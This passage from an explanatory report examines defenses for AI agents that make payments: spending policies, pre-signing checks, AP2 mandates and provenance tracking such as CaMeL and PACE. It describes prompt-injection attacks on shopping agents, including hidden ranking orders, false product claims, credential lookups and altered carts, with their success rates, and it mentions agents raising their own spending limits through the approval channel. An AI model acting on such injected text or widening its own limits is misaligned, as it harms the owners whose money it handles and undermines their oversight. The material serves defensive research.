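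Circle counts the full amount of a USDC or EURC approval toward its spending caps, so an unlimited approval would exceed any cap. Its recipient rules also check who would be able to spend the money. The furniture maker could also set a contract allowlist that leaves out the USDC contract. This would block USDC approvals but still allow plain transfers, which is close to what the sample policy requires. The firm would have to repeat the address rules on every blockchain the agent uses. Circle's guide to these policies doesn't mention permits, so the firm should find out how the wallet handles them before depositing much money.

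### When a person approves

Human approval helps most when the person has checked something that the agent hasn't, for example by phoning the supplier.

The bookkeeper also has to read each request. Suppose the firm pays 40 invoices a month and she approves each one. Of the 480 requests she sees in a year, perhaps one is fraudulent. Approving without looking saves her time on every request and gives the right result 479 times, so she may learn to stop checking. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users click through requests passively, and that an approval step can then create an illusion of oversight, but it gives no figures for how often this happens.

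Ethereum's developers designed ERC-7715 partly because approving every transaction is tedious. Under the sample policy, the bookkeeper reviews only unusually large payments and payments to new addresses, perhaps two or three a month. These requests are rare enough that she will look closely at an unexpected one. But nobody reviews the routine payments, so the caps and the supplier list have to be right.

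The approval screen has to show what the signature will authorize. An agent might describe a request to the bookkeeper as "timber invoice, $4,200" when the data to be signed is an approval for the firm's whole balance. Software outside the agent's control should therefore generate the display from the data itself, and the signer should sign only that data. If anything changes after the bookkeeper approves, the request should go back to her.

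An accurate display can still be useless. An Ethereum address is a string of 40 hexadecimal characters after its prefix, and few people will compare all of them with the address on an invoice. Displaying "New recipient, never paid before" next to the amount would be more helpful. For a token approval, the screen should show who will be able to withdraw the money, how much, and until when. ERC-7715 requires wallets to display permissions clearly and warn users about dangerous ones, but each wallet maker decides how.

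A wallet can require approval for changes to an agent's spending limits as well as for payments. In 2026, Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents can sometimes raise their own limits when they can access the approval channel. Some wallets don't allow limits to change during a task. Cobo, for example, fixes an agent's spending limits once the owner has activated its grant, so if the furniture maker receives an unexpectedly large invoice, the bookkeeper has to issue a new grant or pay it herself.

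## How well do checks before signing work in tests?

The furniture maker's policy should stop the stranger's payment, but only testing it with attacks can show what it lets through. In a September 2026 preprint, *Proof-Gated Signing*, the independent researcher Bravish Ghosh compared several kinds of check on the same 260 scripted scenarios. The best check prevented 93.6 percent of the attacks, but Ghosh designed both that check and the attacks.

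### State drift

Before signing, a wallet can compare a transaction with an allowlist, simulate it on a copy of the ledger, or ask a second language model whether it fits the task. All of these checks rely on the blockchain's state at that moment. By the time the transaction runs, other transactions may have changed balances, prices or even a contract's code. Ghosh calls this state drift. *TxT* (2023), an earlier study of Ethereum, similarly described test transactions as "expiring" once their results no longer match what would really happen.

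Attackers can cause drift on purpose. Suppose the furniture maker's agent trades dollars for ether in a pool, a contract that holds two tokens and sets the price by how much of each it has. In a sandwich attack, an attacker who sees the pending trade buys ether first to push up the price, lets the agent buy at the higher price, and then sells. The simulation was accurate when it ran, but the firm gets less ether than it expected.

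Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft that exploited drift. A phishing site invited a victim to claim some ether, and the wallet's simulation showed a tiny amount coming in. The attackers then changed the contract's state. About 30 seconds later the victim signed and lost 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895. The report doesn't mention an agent, but an agent that trusted the same simulation would have been just as exposed. A fresh simulation just before signing could have revealed this change, but it couldn't have revealed a change made after the victim signed.

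In April 2025, *WalletProbe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) tested 39 browser wallets and security extensions. All ten that could simulate transactions were vulnerable to drift, which the researchers call an inherent limitation of simulators.

Hu and colleagues also found a trick that works without drift. MetaMask and Rabby assumed a fee rate of zero in their simulations, so a contract could check the rate, pay the user if it was zero and take the user's money otherwise. They found 26 contracts from 2024 whose behavior depended on values like this. Both wallets have since stopped showing simulation results for such transactions.

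Agents that don't use a blockchain have the same problem when a file or web page changes between the check and the action. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this with 66 tasks. Combining three countermeasures reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12 to 8 percent.

### Conditions on the outcome

A signature on Ethereum commits the signer to a set of instructions and not to their outcome, as the forum proposal *EIP-draft* points out. But a smart-contract wallet can check the outcome as part of the same transaction and reverse everything if it is unacceptable. Ghosh's method relies on this. The agent has no key. A separate program, the guard, holds it and handles each request in six steps:

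1. It simulates the transaction and records the effects on the wallet's balances, its token approvals, the ownership of its contracts and the amounts that payees receive.
2. It refuses payments to personal addresses that aren't on a list, approvals for untrusted spenders, changes of ownership, and transfers of tokens whose price it doesn't know.
3. It tests the effects against a value policy, for every price within 0.5 percent of the current one.
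4. It derives conditions on the outcome. The wallet may not lose more of any token than it did in the simulation, and must receive at least 99 percent of what the simulation showed coming in. Payees must receive at least what the guard credited to them.
5. It proves that any outcome meeting these conditions also satisfies the value policy. If the proof fails, the guard raises the 99 percent to 100 and tries again, and if that fails too, it refuses.
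6. It signs the transaction together with the conditions. The wallet contract carries out the transaction, checks the conditions, and reverses the whole transaction if any of them fails.

For each token a, let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance, pₐ the price, and πₐ the amount that counts as payment to listed payees. The value policy uses two sums:

L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)pₐ

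L is the unexplained loss, meaning the value that left the wallet and neither came back in another token nor went to a listed payee. V is all the value that left, apart from those payments. The policy requires

L ≤ sV + f and W + L ≤ B,

where W is the loss from earlier transactions in the session. Ghosh set s to 3 percent, f to $25, and the session budget B to $5,000. In words, a transaction may lose up to 3 percent of what it sends out plus $25, as long as the session's total loss stays within $5,000.

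Suppose the furniture maker's agent trades 4,200 USDC for ether worth $4,150. L is $50 and the limit is 0.03 × 4,200 + 25 = $151, so the trade passes. If the ether were worth $3,900, L would be $300 and the guard would refuse. A transfer of 4,200 USDC to the timber supplier counts as a payment, so L is zero and the transfer passes.

For the trade that passes, the wallet must receive at least 99 percent of the expected ether, or about $4,108 worth. The loss is at most about $92 at current prices, and it stays within the limit even at the least favorable prices in the 0.5 percent range. An attacker who moves the market further can make the trade fail, which wastes the network fee, but can't make the firm accept a worse price.

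The proof assumes that the guard has sole control of the key, that its prices are right, and that the tokens it tracks report balances accurately. It doesn't cover signed messages such as permits, because they bypass the wallet's transaction check. The signer has to reject them separately.

In *EIP-7906*, which is still a draft, Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues (2025) propose building outcome conditions into Ethereum itself. If a condition failed, the network would reverse the transaction's main effects but keep the fee. They warn that an incomplete set of conditions can create a false sense of security. They also note that a condition protects only the transaction that carries it, so old token approvals remain usable.

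### Results from 260 scenarios

Ghosh built a small market on a local test blockchain and gave the wallet test assets worth about $1.85 million. The scenarios covered 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of ordinary transaction, each with ten variants. Scripts produced the requests, as if an injection had already taken over the agent. Ghosh counted a scenario as harmful if, with no defense, the attacker gained more than $1, the money was destroyed, or the firm's vault changed owner. This definition doesn't depend on the guard's policy.

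| Defense | Attacks prevented, of 140 | Ordinary transactions passed, of 120 | Total lost to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation with the value policy, but no conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full method without checks on what payees receive | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full method | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

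Fifty of the attacks used drift. Simulation alone missed all 50 and the allowlist missed 40, but none of the 50 attacks made money against the full method. In 40 cases, the wallet reversed the transaction. In the other ten, the attacker could read the conditions in the pending transaction and looked for a sandwich attack that would satisfy them, but trading fees made every such attack unprofitable. Against an unguarded wallet, the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. In a different market, an attacker might take up to about 1 percent of the expected proceeds, because the conditions allow a shortfall of that size.

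The checks on what payees receive matter because some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer. In one attack, the attacker owned such a token, set the fee to zero before the guard's check, and then raised it to between 30 and 90 percent. The wallet sent the right amount, but the payee received only part of it and the attacker kept the rest. An independent audit found a related flaw in Ghosh's first version of the guard, which counted the amount the agent meant to pay even when the payee received less.

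The ranking of the defenses depends heavily on how many attacks use drift. Without the 50 drift attacks, the allowlist would have prevented all 90 remaining attacks, while simulation and the full method would each have prevented 81. Ghosh didn't measure how often drift affects real transactions and considers measuring this the most valuable next step.

*EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) comes closest to measuring how changes to the ledger after a check affect a transaction. The study reran transactions from September 2025 on Ethereum and Base against the ledger as it had been up to 20 blocks earlier, and recorded whether they succeeded and how much computation they used. Using the older ledger affected some types of transaction more than others. On Base, the effect was much stronger for transactions by bots that profit from the order of other people's trades. The study didn't measure how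 much money users lost.

Drift poses little risk to an agent that only sends USDC to listed suppliers, because the transaction fixes the amount and the recipient, and the stranger doesn't control the USDC contract. The furniture maker would therefore get most of its protection from the allowlist. An agent that trades also needs conditions on the outcome, because the amount it receives can change after it signs.

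The preprint gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 88 to 97 percent for the full method's prevention rate. This is too narrow as a guide to other attacks, because the ten variants of each attack nearly always ended the same way, which makes the 140 results closer to 14 independent ones. Ghosh acknowledges that the contracts are simplified, that the test replayed no real thefts, and that the rate doesn't predict performance against real attacks. A second run gave identical results, but that only shows that the same code behaves consistently.

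The full method wrongly refused three large trades, worth between $100,000 and $117,000. The trades cost 2.2 to 2.6 percent, below the 3 percent limit, but allowing for uncertain prices added about one percentage point and pushed them over the limit. The allowlist refused 20 ordinary transactions, ten of them trades on a legitimate pool that wasn't on its list.

Ghosh also ran five longer sessions of 40 ordinary transactions each. In three of them, normal trading costs used up the $5,000 budget after 23 to 31 transactions. A firm that trades often would need a larger budget, which would also let an attacker take more. The method itself adds little delay or expense. Each check took about 0.16 seconds, and the extra network fee would be about $1 in one of Ghosh's examples.

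### Bad trades within the rules

The full method failed to prevent nine attacks, all of which used the series of small bad trades mentioned earlier. The attacker ran a pool that paid slightly less than a fair price, so each trade lost about 1.8 percent. That is within the 3 percent limit, and the guard can't distinguish such a trade from an honest one at a poor price.

Only the session budget limited the loss. With it, the attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 when nothing stopped the trades. In the tenth variant, the guard refused the first trade because it would have lost too much. The budget resets each session, so an attacker who kept control for ten sessions could take close to $50,000.

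The allowlist stopped all ten variants because the attacker's pool wasn't on it. Together, the allowlist and the full method would have prevented all 140 attacks in the test, but they would have passed only 100 of the 120 ordinary transactions. Neither would stop a series of small losses in a pool the owner had approved.

### A second model as reviewer

Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The model saw the user's task and a readable version of each request, and answered "allow" or "deny". It prevented 58.3 percent of the attacks, compared with 93.3 percent for the full method. In the stranger's attack, where the attacker replaces the payee on an invoice, the model approved two of five payments. An allowlist would have stopped all five.

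When Ghosh added the simulation's results, the reviewer prevented the same share of attacks overall but caught different ones. It recognized all five fake pools, up from one, but it also approved all five trades in a pool whose owner replaced the code after the check, up from two. The simulation had looked clean because it ran before the replacement. Five cases are too few to measure the size of this effect, but a clean simulation could plausibly reassure a reviewer even though the code can still change afterward.

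The reviewer caught some risks that the guard doesn't check for. Without the simulation, it rejected all five trades that were open to a sandwich attack, because the agent had set no minimum for what it would receive. It also rejected all five harmless trades that had no minimum. This caution was reasonable, but it would be a nuisance if the firm made many such trades.

Other tests of models as reviewers are also discouraging. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (Rahman, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on records of attacks on a test bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. For three of the four attacks, the models identified the cause in an average of 6 percent of runs. Most recognized the fourth, in which someone took over the bridge's administration without a valid signature, but they also flagged nearly as many legitimate changes of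 administrator. Llama 3.3 70B flagged all 400 records of failed attacks but only 100 of the 400 successful ones. These results, from November 2026, cover completed transactions. The tests also included none of the strongest commercial models, so a better reviewer might do well where these failed.

In October 2025, Liu, Li and Li reported better results in *DeepTx*. Their system, DeepTx, simulates a transaction and uses a consensus of several models to judge whether it is safe. With its default model, GPT-4o, it detected 89 percent of phishing transactions, but only 22 percent when the researchers removed data about the website and the lists of known scams. An agent that pays through a tool call may have no website to examine, so its detection rate may be closer to the lower figure. The test had only 12 phishing transactions and two harmless ones.

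### Agents under attack

In the scripted scenarios, Ghosh assumes that every injection works. To find out what a model would actually request, Ghosh also ran Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku as live agents on the same ten tasks, once each, for a total of 20 episodes. Six of the tasks contained an injection, so there were 12 attacks.

Eight of the 12 failed because the model didn't do what the attacker wanted. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake pool, and neither paid an invented fee, although Haiku avoided it by abandoning the whole task. Opus 5.5 refused a request to hand over ownership of a vault, and a safety filter blocked Haiku's attempt to comply, as happened with the airdrop described earlier.

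Both models proposed depositing money in a fake bridge described in the documentation they read. A deposit in a fake bridge can look the same as a deposit in a real one, so the models had little evidence that the bridge was fake. The guard blocked the deposit because ether would leave the wallet and nothing would come back. It would block a deposit in a real bridge for the same reason unless the owner had authorized that bridge in advance, so protection against this attack depends on how carefully the owner chooses which bridges to authorize.

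Twenty episodes are too few to estimate a success rate, and agents that detect a test may be more careful than they would be in real use.

### Tests of other guards

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. By March 2026, 74.6 percent of attempts had succeeded under a permissive policy, while none of the 879 attempts under the strictest policy had. In several sessions, players convinced the model, but the policy engine still refused the transfer.

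The strictest policy gave the agent no permissions and a spending limit of $0, so it would have blocked an honest customer's payment too. This makes the zero less impressive. The contest confirms that persuading the model doesn't change the policy, but it doesn't show that a useful policy would be as safe. Uchibeke, who founded the company that makes the engine, acknowledges that the engine judged each request separately, so many small transfers could add up to more than the owner intended.

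A wallet's warnings are a weaker guard, because the user can ignore them and many wallets don't give them when they should. Of the 39 extensions Hu and colleagues tested, 29 had gaps in their warnings about token approvals. Some warned about the standard function for granting an approval but not about others with the same effect, and 20 treated equivalent unlimited approvals differently. A signer that blocks approvals by function name could have the same gap, which is one reason the furniture maker's policy refuses everything it doesn't explicitly permit.

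Well-chosen rules can do much better. Zhao and colleagues added seven rules to the preset policies of the software around their test agent, including restrictions on access to wallet credentials. In May 2026, this reduced their attacks' success rate to zero. The rules rarely interrupted a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, but they didn't cover many of the tools used in those tasks. Like Ghosh, the researchers had written both the attacks and the rules.

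*NOMOS* (2026) tested a software gate between the model and its tools that enforces rules derived from a written policy. In banking tasks reported in October 2026, hijacked agents tried to use the attacker's account or password 183 times, and the gate blocked every attempt. It also worked against an adaptive attack and with a second model. Most of the attacks depended on who would receive the money, so a few rules about recipients and passwords were enough to stop them. But those rules don't stop an injection that makes the agent send money to someone the customer has paid before.

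## Can an attacker profit from payments the agent is allowed to make?

Suppose the furniture maker's glue supplier is dishonest. It is on the supplier list because the furniture maker buys glue from it. It emails the agent that it now collects payments for the timber supplier too. If the model acts on the email, it requests a payment of $4,200 to the glue supplier's address. The signer accepts the request because the address is approved and the amount is within every cap.

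When the agent shops around, an attacker doesn't need to impersonate anyone. The bookkeeper might ask for an orbital sander costing no more than $200. One shop has a suitable model for $90, and another has a similar one for $160. The second shop's owner falsely writes in the product description that the manufacturer has discontinued the $90 model and that the $160 one replaces it. The agent relies on this claim and buys the $160 sander. The firm pays $70 too much, although the signature is valid and the amount is within the limit.

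### How AP2's signed mandates work

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let agents shop on people's behalf. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards.

AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. An earlier version, which PayPal describes, had Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, and researchers still use those names. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the current process. With the bookkeeper present, it works like this:

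1. The agent searches the shops and chooses a sander. The shop returns a checkout that lists the item and price, and signs it.
2. The agent sends the checkout to a "trusted surface", a program without a language model, such as a wallet app. The program shows the bookkeeper the purchase, and she approves it by signing both mandates.
3. The credential provider, which holds the firm's card details, checks the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
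4. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate contains the fingerprint of the checkout it signed. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to the same checkout and takes the payment.
5. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence if anyone disputes the purchase.

If the bookkeeper will be away, she signs "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and a set of constraints instead of a finished purchase. The agent later signs the finished purchase, and the shop and the credential provider check it against her constraints. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the constraints on payment, including permitted payees, a range for each amount and a total budget. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* adds permitted shops and a list of acceptable products. Ordinary code must make all these checks, even when a company uses a language model for the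 rest of its work.

### What the signatures prove

The mandates for the sander prove that the bookkeeper approved it at this price, or that her agent bought it within her constraints. They also prove that the shop made the offer and that nobody changed it afterwards. They don't prove that the shop's description was true, or that the agent would have chosen the same sander without reading the description.

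Even a careful bookkeeper may not notice the problem. The approval screen correctly shows a $160 sander from a real shop, and there is no reason for it to show the $90 model that the agent rejected.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. If an injection makes the agent choose a bad product, the protocol relies on the constraints to limit the damage. Here again, the constraints cap only the worst-case loss, so a $200 limit doesn't prevent a $70 overcharge that stays below it.

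### An injected order in a shoe listing

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether a shop's text could change what an AP2 agent recommends. In January 2026 they built a shopping system that followed AP2's process for purchases made while the user is present. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran all four agents, which handled the shopping, the shop, the payment processing and the user's credentials. Every request was for outdoor basketball shoes.

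The agent ranked the shoes sensibly in ten trials with ordinary product descriptions. Debi and colleagues then hid an instruction in one description to rank that product first, and the agent did so in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences, such as brand. In the other four, the product partly matched those preferences, so the hidden text's influence is harder to judge.

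Ten successes in ten trials can't establish a rate of 100 percent, because a true rate of 74 percent would produce the same result about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10). The experiment used one request and one now-old model, and it measured the ranking rather than completed purchases. But a shop that always ranks first has a large advantage, and the mandates would have been valid in every case.

In another test, a customer attacked the system by typing a request for another customer's data. The system exposed the data in two of ten trials and partly attempted to in three more. No mandate could have prevented this, because the agent looks up payment details before there is a purchase to sign.

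### A false fact instead of an order

In September 2026, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman) tested a wider set of attacks on version 0.2.0 of AP2's own sample software. The user was honest, and all the hostile text came from a shop. The table gives the results for the inexpensive Gemini models that the sample software uses by default or will move to.

| Attack | What the shop's text does | Model | Success rate |
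|---|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup | Orders the agent to fetch another customer's payment method | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 scenarios |
| Altered cart | Orders the agent to add an item, raise a price or redirect the payment, for example | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 scenarios |
| Selection | Makes a false claim that favors a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 scenarios |

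Louck and colleagues improved the wording of the two kinds of instruction over three rounds, using the same model throughout. The success rate rose from 32 to 90 percent for the credential lookup and from 14 to 56 percent for the altered cart. A shop could refine its wording in the same way. Google has accepted the credential attack as a bug of moderate severity.

The selection attack is the false claim about the sander. It contains no order, so a model can't resist it by ignoring orders in a web page. The attack worked on all 17 Google models in the test, at rates from 23.3 to 73.3 percent, and more capable models weren't reliably safer. It worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.1 percent of the time and on GPT-5.5 in 41.1 percent of scenarios.

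The attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2 percent of cases. In the others, the model declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, asked the shop about availability, or suggested a different product. Models can therefore learn to check convenient claims, so a better model is worth using even though it can't guarantee that an attack will fail.

The researchers also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never recommended the more expensive product in 12 trials with a page that lacked the claim. The assistant's protection seems to cover text that users type but not web pages that it fetches, which is how it would read a shop's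 text.

Louck and colleagues show that a single sentence can change many agents' choices. They didn't test people, so their results don't show that agents are easier to fool than people. A human shopper might also believe that a cheaper model was no longer available.

### Checking the purchase against the listing

Louck and colleagues also built a defense, A-VIP, which checks the purchase rather than the shop's wording. It handles each attack differently:

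- **Credential lookup.** The agent can no longer name a customer. It sends the number of the current session and receives a single-use token that works only for one cart and one merchant.
- **Altered cart.** Software records each product and price when the agent displays it. It rejects a cart if an item wasn't on display, a price has changed, the quantity is too high or the total doesn't add up. The payee must also be the shop that displayed the product.
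- **Selection.** The agent has to ask the user before it buys anything more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request, unless the user has stated a budget.

The cart checks rejected all seven kinds of altered cart without rejecting any legitimate ones. They compare identities and numbers, so an attacker can't get past them by rephrasing the text. A-VIP's scanner for suspicious wording, which it also uses, did much worse. It wrongly flagged 12 percent of harmless text in one test, and attackers who could see its verdicts got 79 percent of their cart-altering instructions past it.

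AP2's constraints would have stopped some of the altered carts. Louck and colleagues applied them to attacks that had succeeded against 27 models. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 redirected payments. A ceiling at the expected price rejected all 534 carts with an inflated price, in which the shop charged $401.35 for an item listed at $349. The ceiling accepted all 597 carts with an unwanted extra item, because their totals hadn't changed. But the sample agent for users who are present sets no constraints, so a developer who copies it has to add them.

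Louck and colleagues ran the cart checks on 68 carts from successful selection attacks. All the checks accepted every cart, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. The rule about asking the user flagged all 68, because the promoted product always cost more than the cheapest match.

That rule can make the agent ask unnecessary questions when the user has a good reason to buy the more expensive product. In 24 such requests, the agent asked for confirmation in all 16 that stated no budget and in none of the eight that did. Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing protection. This is true only if the user is content with any purchase within the budget. With the bookkeeper's $200 limit, the agent would not ask about the $160 sander, and the dishonest shop would keep the extra $70. A budget close to the price she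 expects to pay would protect her better.

A-VIP also misses a bad product at the lowest price and an unwanted accessory that the shop sells as part of the same item. The user can still approve every request without reading it.

### Tracking where each value came from

The strict alternative is to track provenance (which source each piece of data came from) in software outside the model. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes how the parts fit together.

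For the bookkeeper's request to pay the timber supplier's latest invoice, the planning model might write this program:

```
email = find_latest_email("timber supplier invoice")
invoice = extract(email, ["amount", "account"])
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The program would then run like this:

1. The planning model writes the program from the bookkeeper's request alone. It never reads the firm's mail, so nothing the stranger writes can add a step.
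2. An interpreter, ordinary software that carries out the program line by line, searches the mail. Suppose it finds the stranger's message.
3. A quarantined model reads the message and returns an amount and an account number. It has no tools, so it can't act on an order in the email to forward the firm's files.
4. The interpreter labels both values as coming from that email.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter applies a policy. If the policy accepts account numbers only from the supplier list or from the bookkeeper, it refuses the payment.

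Separating the two models wouldn't be enough without the labels. The program would still copy the stranger's account number from the email into the payment call, even though the stranger had never influenced the plan.

A better program would take the account number from the supplier list and only the amount from the email. The real invoice would then go through. A false invoice could make the firm overpay the timber supplier, but the stranger would get nothing.

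An allowlist in the signer also blocks payments to the stranger, but it allows payments to the glue firm, which is on the list. CaMeL can also stop the glue firm from diverting the payment to itself. The bookkeeper's request names the timber supplier, so the program looks up that supplier's account, and the glue firm's email cannot substitute another.

### The price of provenance

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and other researchers released in 2024, tests agents on simulated tasks in areas such as email and banking, with injections in the data their tools return. In a June 2025 revision of their CaMeL paper, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. These figures are now out of date because they come from old models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups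 of agents, predicts that the gap will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than simple filters, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. The delay matters little for an invoice due next week but could matter for a trading agent.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the design needs tools with a clear meaning. A policy can check the account number in a call to "pay", but it can do little with an agent that pays by clicking and typing on a bank's website, because a click doesn't show where the money is going.

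The labels also protect only against influence that CaMeL tracks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes two leaks in this tracking and notes that CaMeL has no proof that the tracking is complete. Such a proof would have to cover indirect influence. For example, if a program pays the invoice only when an email confirms delivery, the email determines whether the firm pays, even though the payment call contains no value from it.

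### Newer designs

*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) checks every tool call just before it runs. One check traces whether untrusted data or secrets could reach a dangerous action. Another compares the call's effects with permissions that software derives from the user's request alone. For example, a request to pay a timber supplier does not permit a payment to a stranger.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defenses and tied for the lowest in 14. On full benchmarks, agents using PACE completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than undefended agents. In a study of 1,167 paired cases, checking permissions provided most of the security, which supports focusing defenses on what an agent is allowed to do.

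These results look better than CaMeL's, but the tested version lacks PACE's full guarantee. Li and colleagues prove that guarantee for a stricter version, while the tested one can restore a call that the tracing check would block. The stricter version could have greater drawbacks. They also ran a small adaptive attack, which failed against all 30 targets. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9.5 percent, and every target was an action outside the user's permissions, so the attack did not test permitted actions such as buying the wrong sander.

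*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes software that enforces a rule much like the one in David C's article for the NCSC. The software tracks everyone whose text has influenced an action, and allows the action only if each of them has permission to take it.

Applied literally, this rule would block the real invoice along with the stranger's, since the timber supplier has no right to spend the furniture maker's money either. The firm would need a narrower permission, such as letting the supplier's messages influence payments to its own listed account. Conflux includes checks on the details of an action, which might be able to express such a permission. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't say how many tasks an agent could still complete. Their AgentDojo runs in November 2026 covered only reading, so there is no figure to compare with CaMeL's or PACE's.

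They do prove a useful limit on their own approach. Software can't choose between two permitted actions if it has information only about who influenced an action and what each person may do. The bookkeeper may buy either sander, and her permissions are the same whichever one she prefers. Choosing correctly requires information about which one she wants, and an attacker can interfere with that choice without exceeding anyone's authority.

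### When the choice depends on untrusted text

If the furniture maker used CaMeL to buy the sander, the planning model might write a program that collects the listings, has the quarantined model pick the best one, and pays for it. The quarantined model reads the false claim and picks the $160 sander. The program has run as planned, and the interpreter has a record that the choice came from the shops' text. Accepting the choice gives the dishonest shop its sale, but refusing any choice based on that text would stop the agent from shopping.

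More detailed labels wouldn't solve this. Once the quarantined model has read five listings together, any of them may have affected its answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the influence of different sources inside a model as an open research problem. Even a label that correctly named the dishonest shop wouldn't be a reason for suspicion, because every shop's description is supposed to help sell its product.

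The missing information has to come from somewhere else, and the best source depends on the task:

| Task | What the untrusted text supplies | A better source |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a known supplier | Amount and due date | The firm's own order records |
| Pay a supplier that has changed banks | New account number | A call to the phone number on file |
| Pay a new contractor | Name and account number | The person who hired the contractor |
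| Buy a particular product | Price and seller | The signed checkout, and a list of permitted shops |
| Buy "a good sander" | Which product is best | A person, or reviews the seller can't edit |

Some of what a shop writes is more reliable than the rest. A shop that signs a checkout for $90 has committed itself to that price, so a program can compare prices without trusting anyone's description. The more expensive shop commits itself to nothing by claiming that the $90 sander is discontinued, but the agent could test that claim by trying to buy the sander.

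The firm could therefore let ordinary code choose the cheapest listing that meets the request. This would work well for standard-size screws, but for a sander it would encourage sellers to offer the worst machine that technically qualifies. The code would still have to rely on information from the seller to check whether a listing qualifies.

The bookkeeper could instead use AP2's list of acceptable products. If the list contains only the $90 sander, an agent that believes the false claim can't buy the other one. But under AP2, the shopping agent drafts the constraints that the user signs. If it has already read the shops' pages, the false claim may have led it to leave the cheaper sander off the list it shows her. The agent could avoid this by drafting the constraints from her request before it reads any listings, as long as she can say which products she would accept.

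### Small gains from many buyers

A spending limit caps what each owner can lose, but not what an attacker can gain from all owners together. Suppose 50,000 agents shop for a sander in a year, the false claim persuades 40 percent of them, and the shop makes $50 on each extra sale. The shop earns $1 million, and no agent has spent more than its owner allowed. These numbers are invented, but with enough buyers any small amount adds up, including the few dollars requested by the websites Zscaler found.

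Small losses are also rarely worth investigating. If the bookkeeper's time costs $40 an hour and an odd charge takes her 15 minutes to investigate, the firm spends $10 looking into a $3 payment. Ignoring the charge is reasonable for one firm, but if every firm does the same, nobody reports the attacker.

AP2 has a budget constraint for repeated purchases, which requires the companies checking the payments to keep a running total. It is less strict about an open mandate meant for a single purchase. The agent is not supposed to approve several checkouts with the same mandate, but it may ignore this rule if an attacker controls it. Payment companies may reject the extra purchases but don't have to. The furniture maker could therefore lose more than $200 on a $200 mandate, so it should find out whether its provider rejects them.

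A marketplace or card network can more easily notice the pattern because it sees payments from many buyers. It can compare complaints about a seller and remove them, which no single buyer's spending limit can do. A dishonest shop on AP2 also takes a greater risk than a stranger with a blockchain address, because it has to sign its offers and may have to answer a card dispute.

In that dispute, however, the mandates could help the shop, because they show that the bookkeeper, or an agent acting within her constraints, approved the purchase. In AP2's example checkout, the shop signs the product's title and price and its own shipping and return policies, but not the description that persuaded the agent. To show that the shop lied, the furniture maker would need its own copy of the page as the agent read it.
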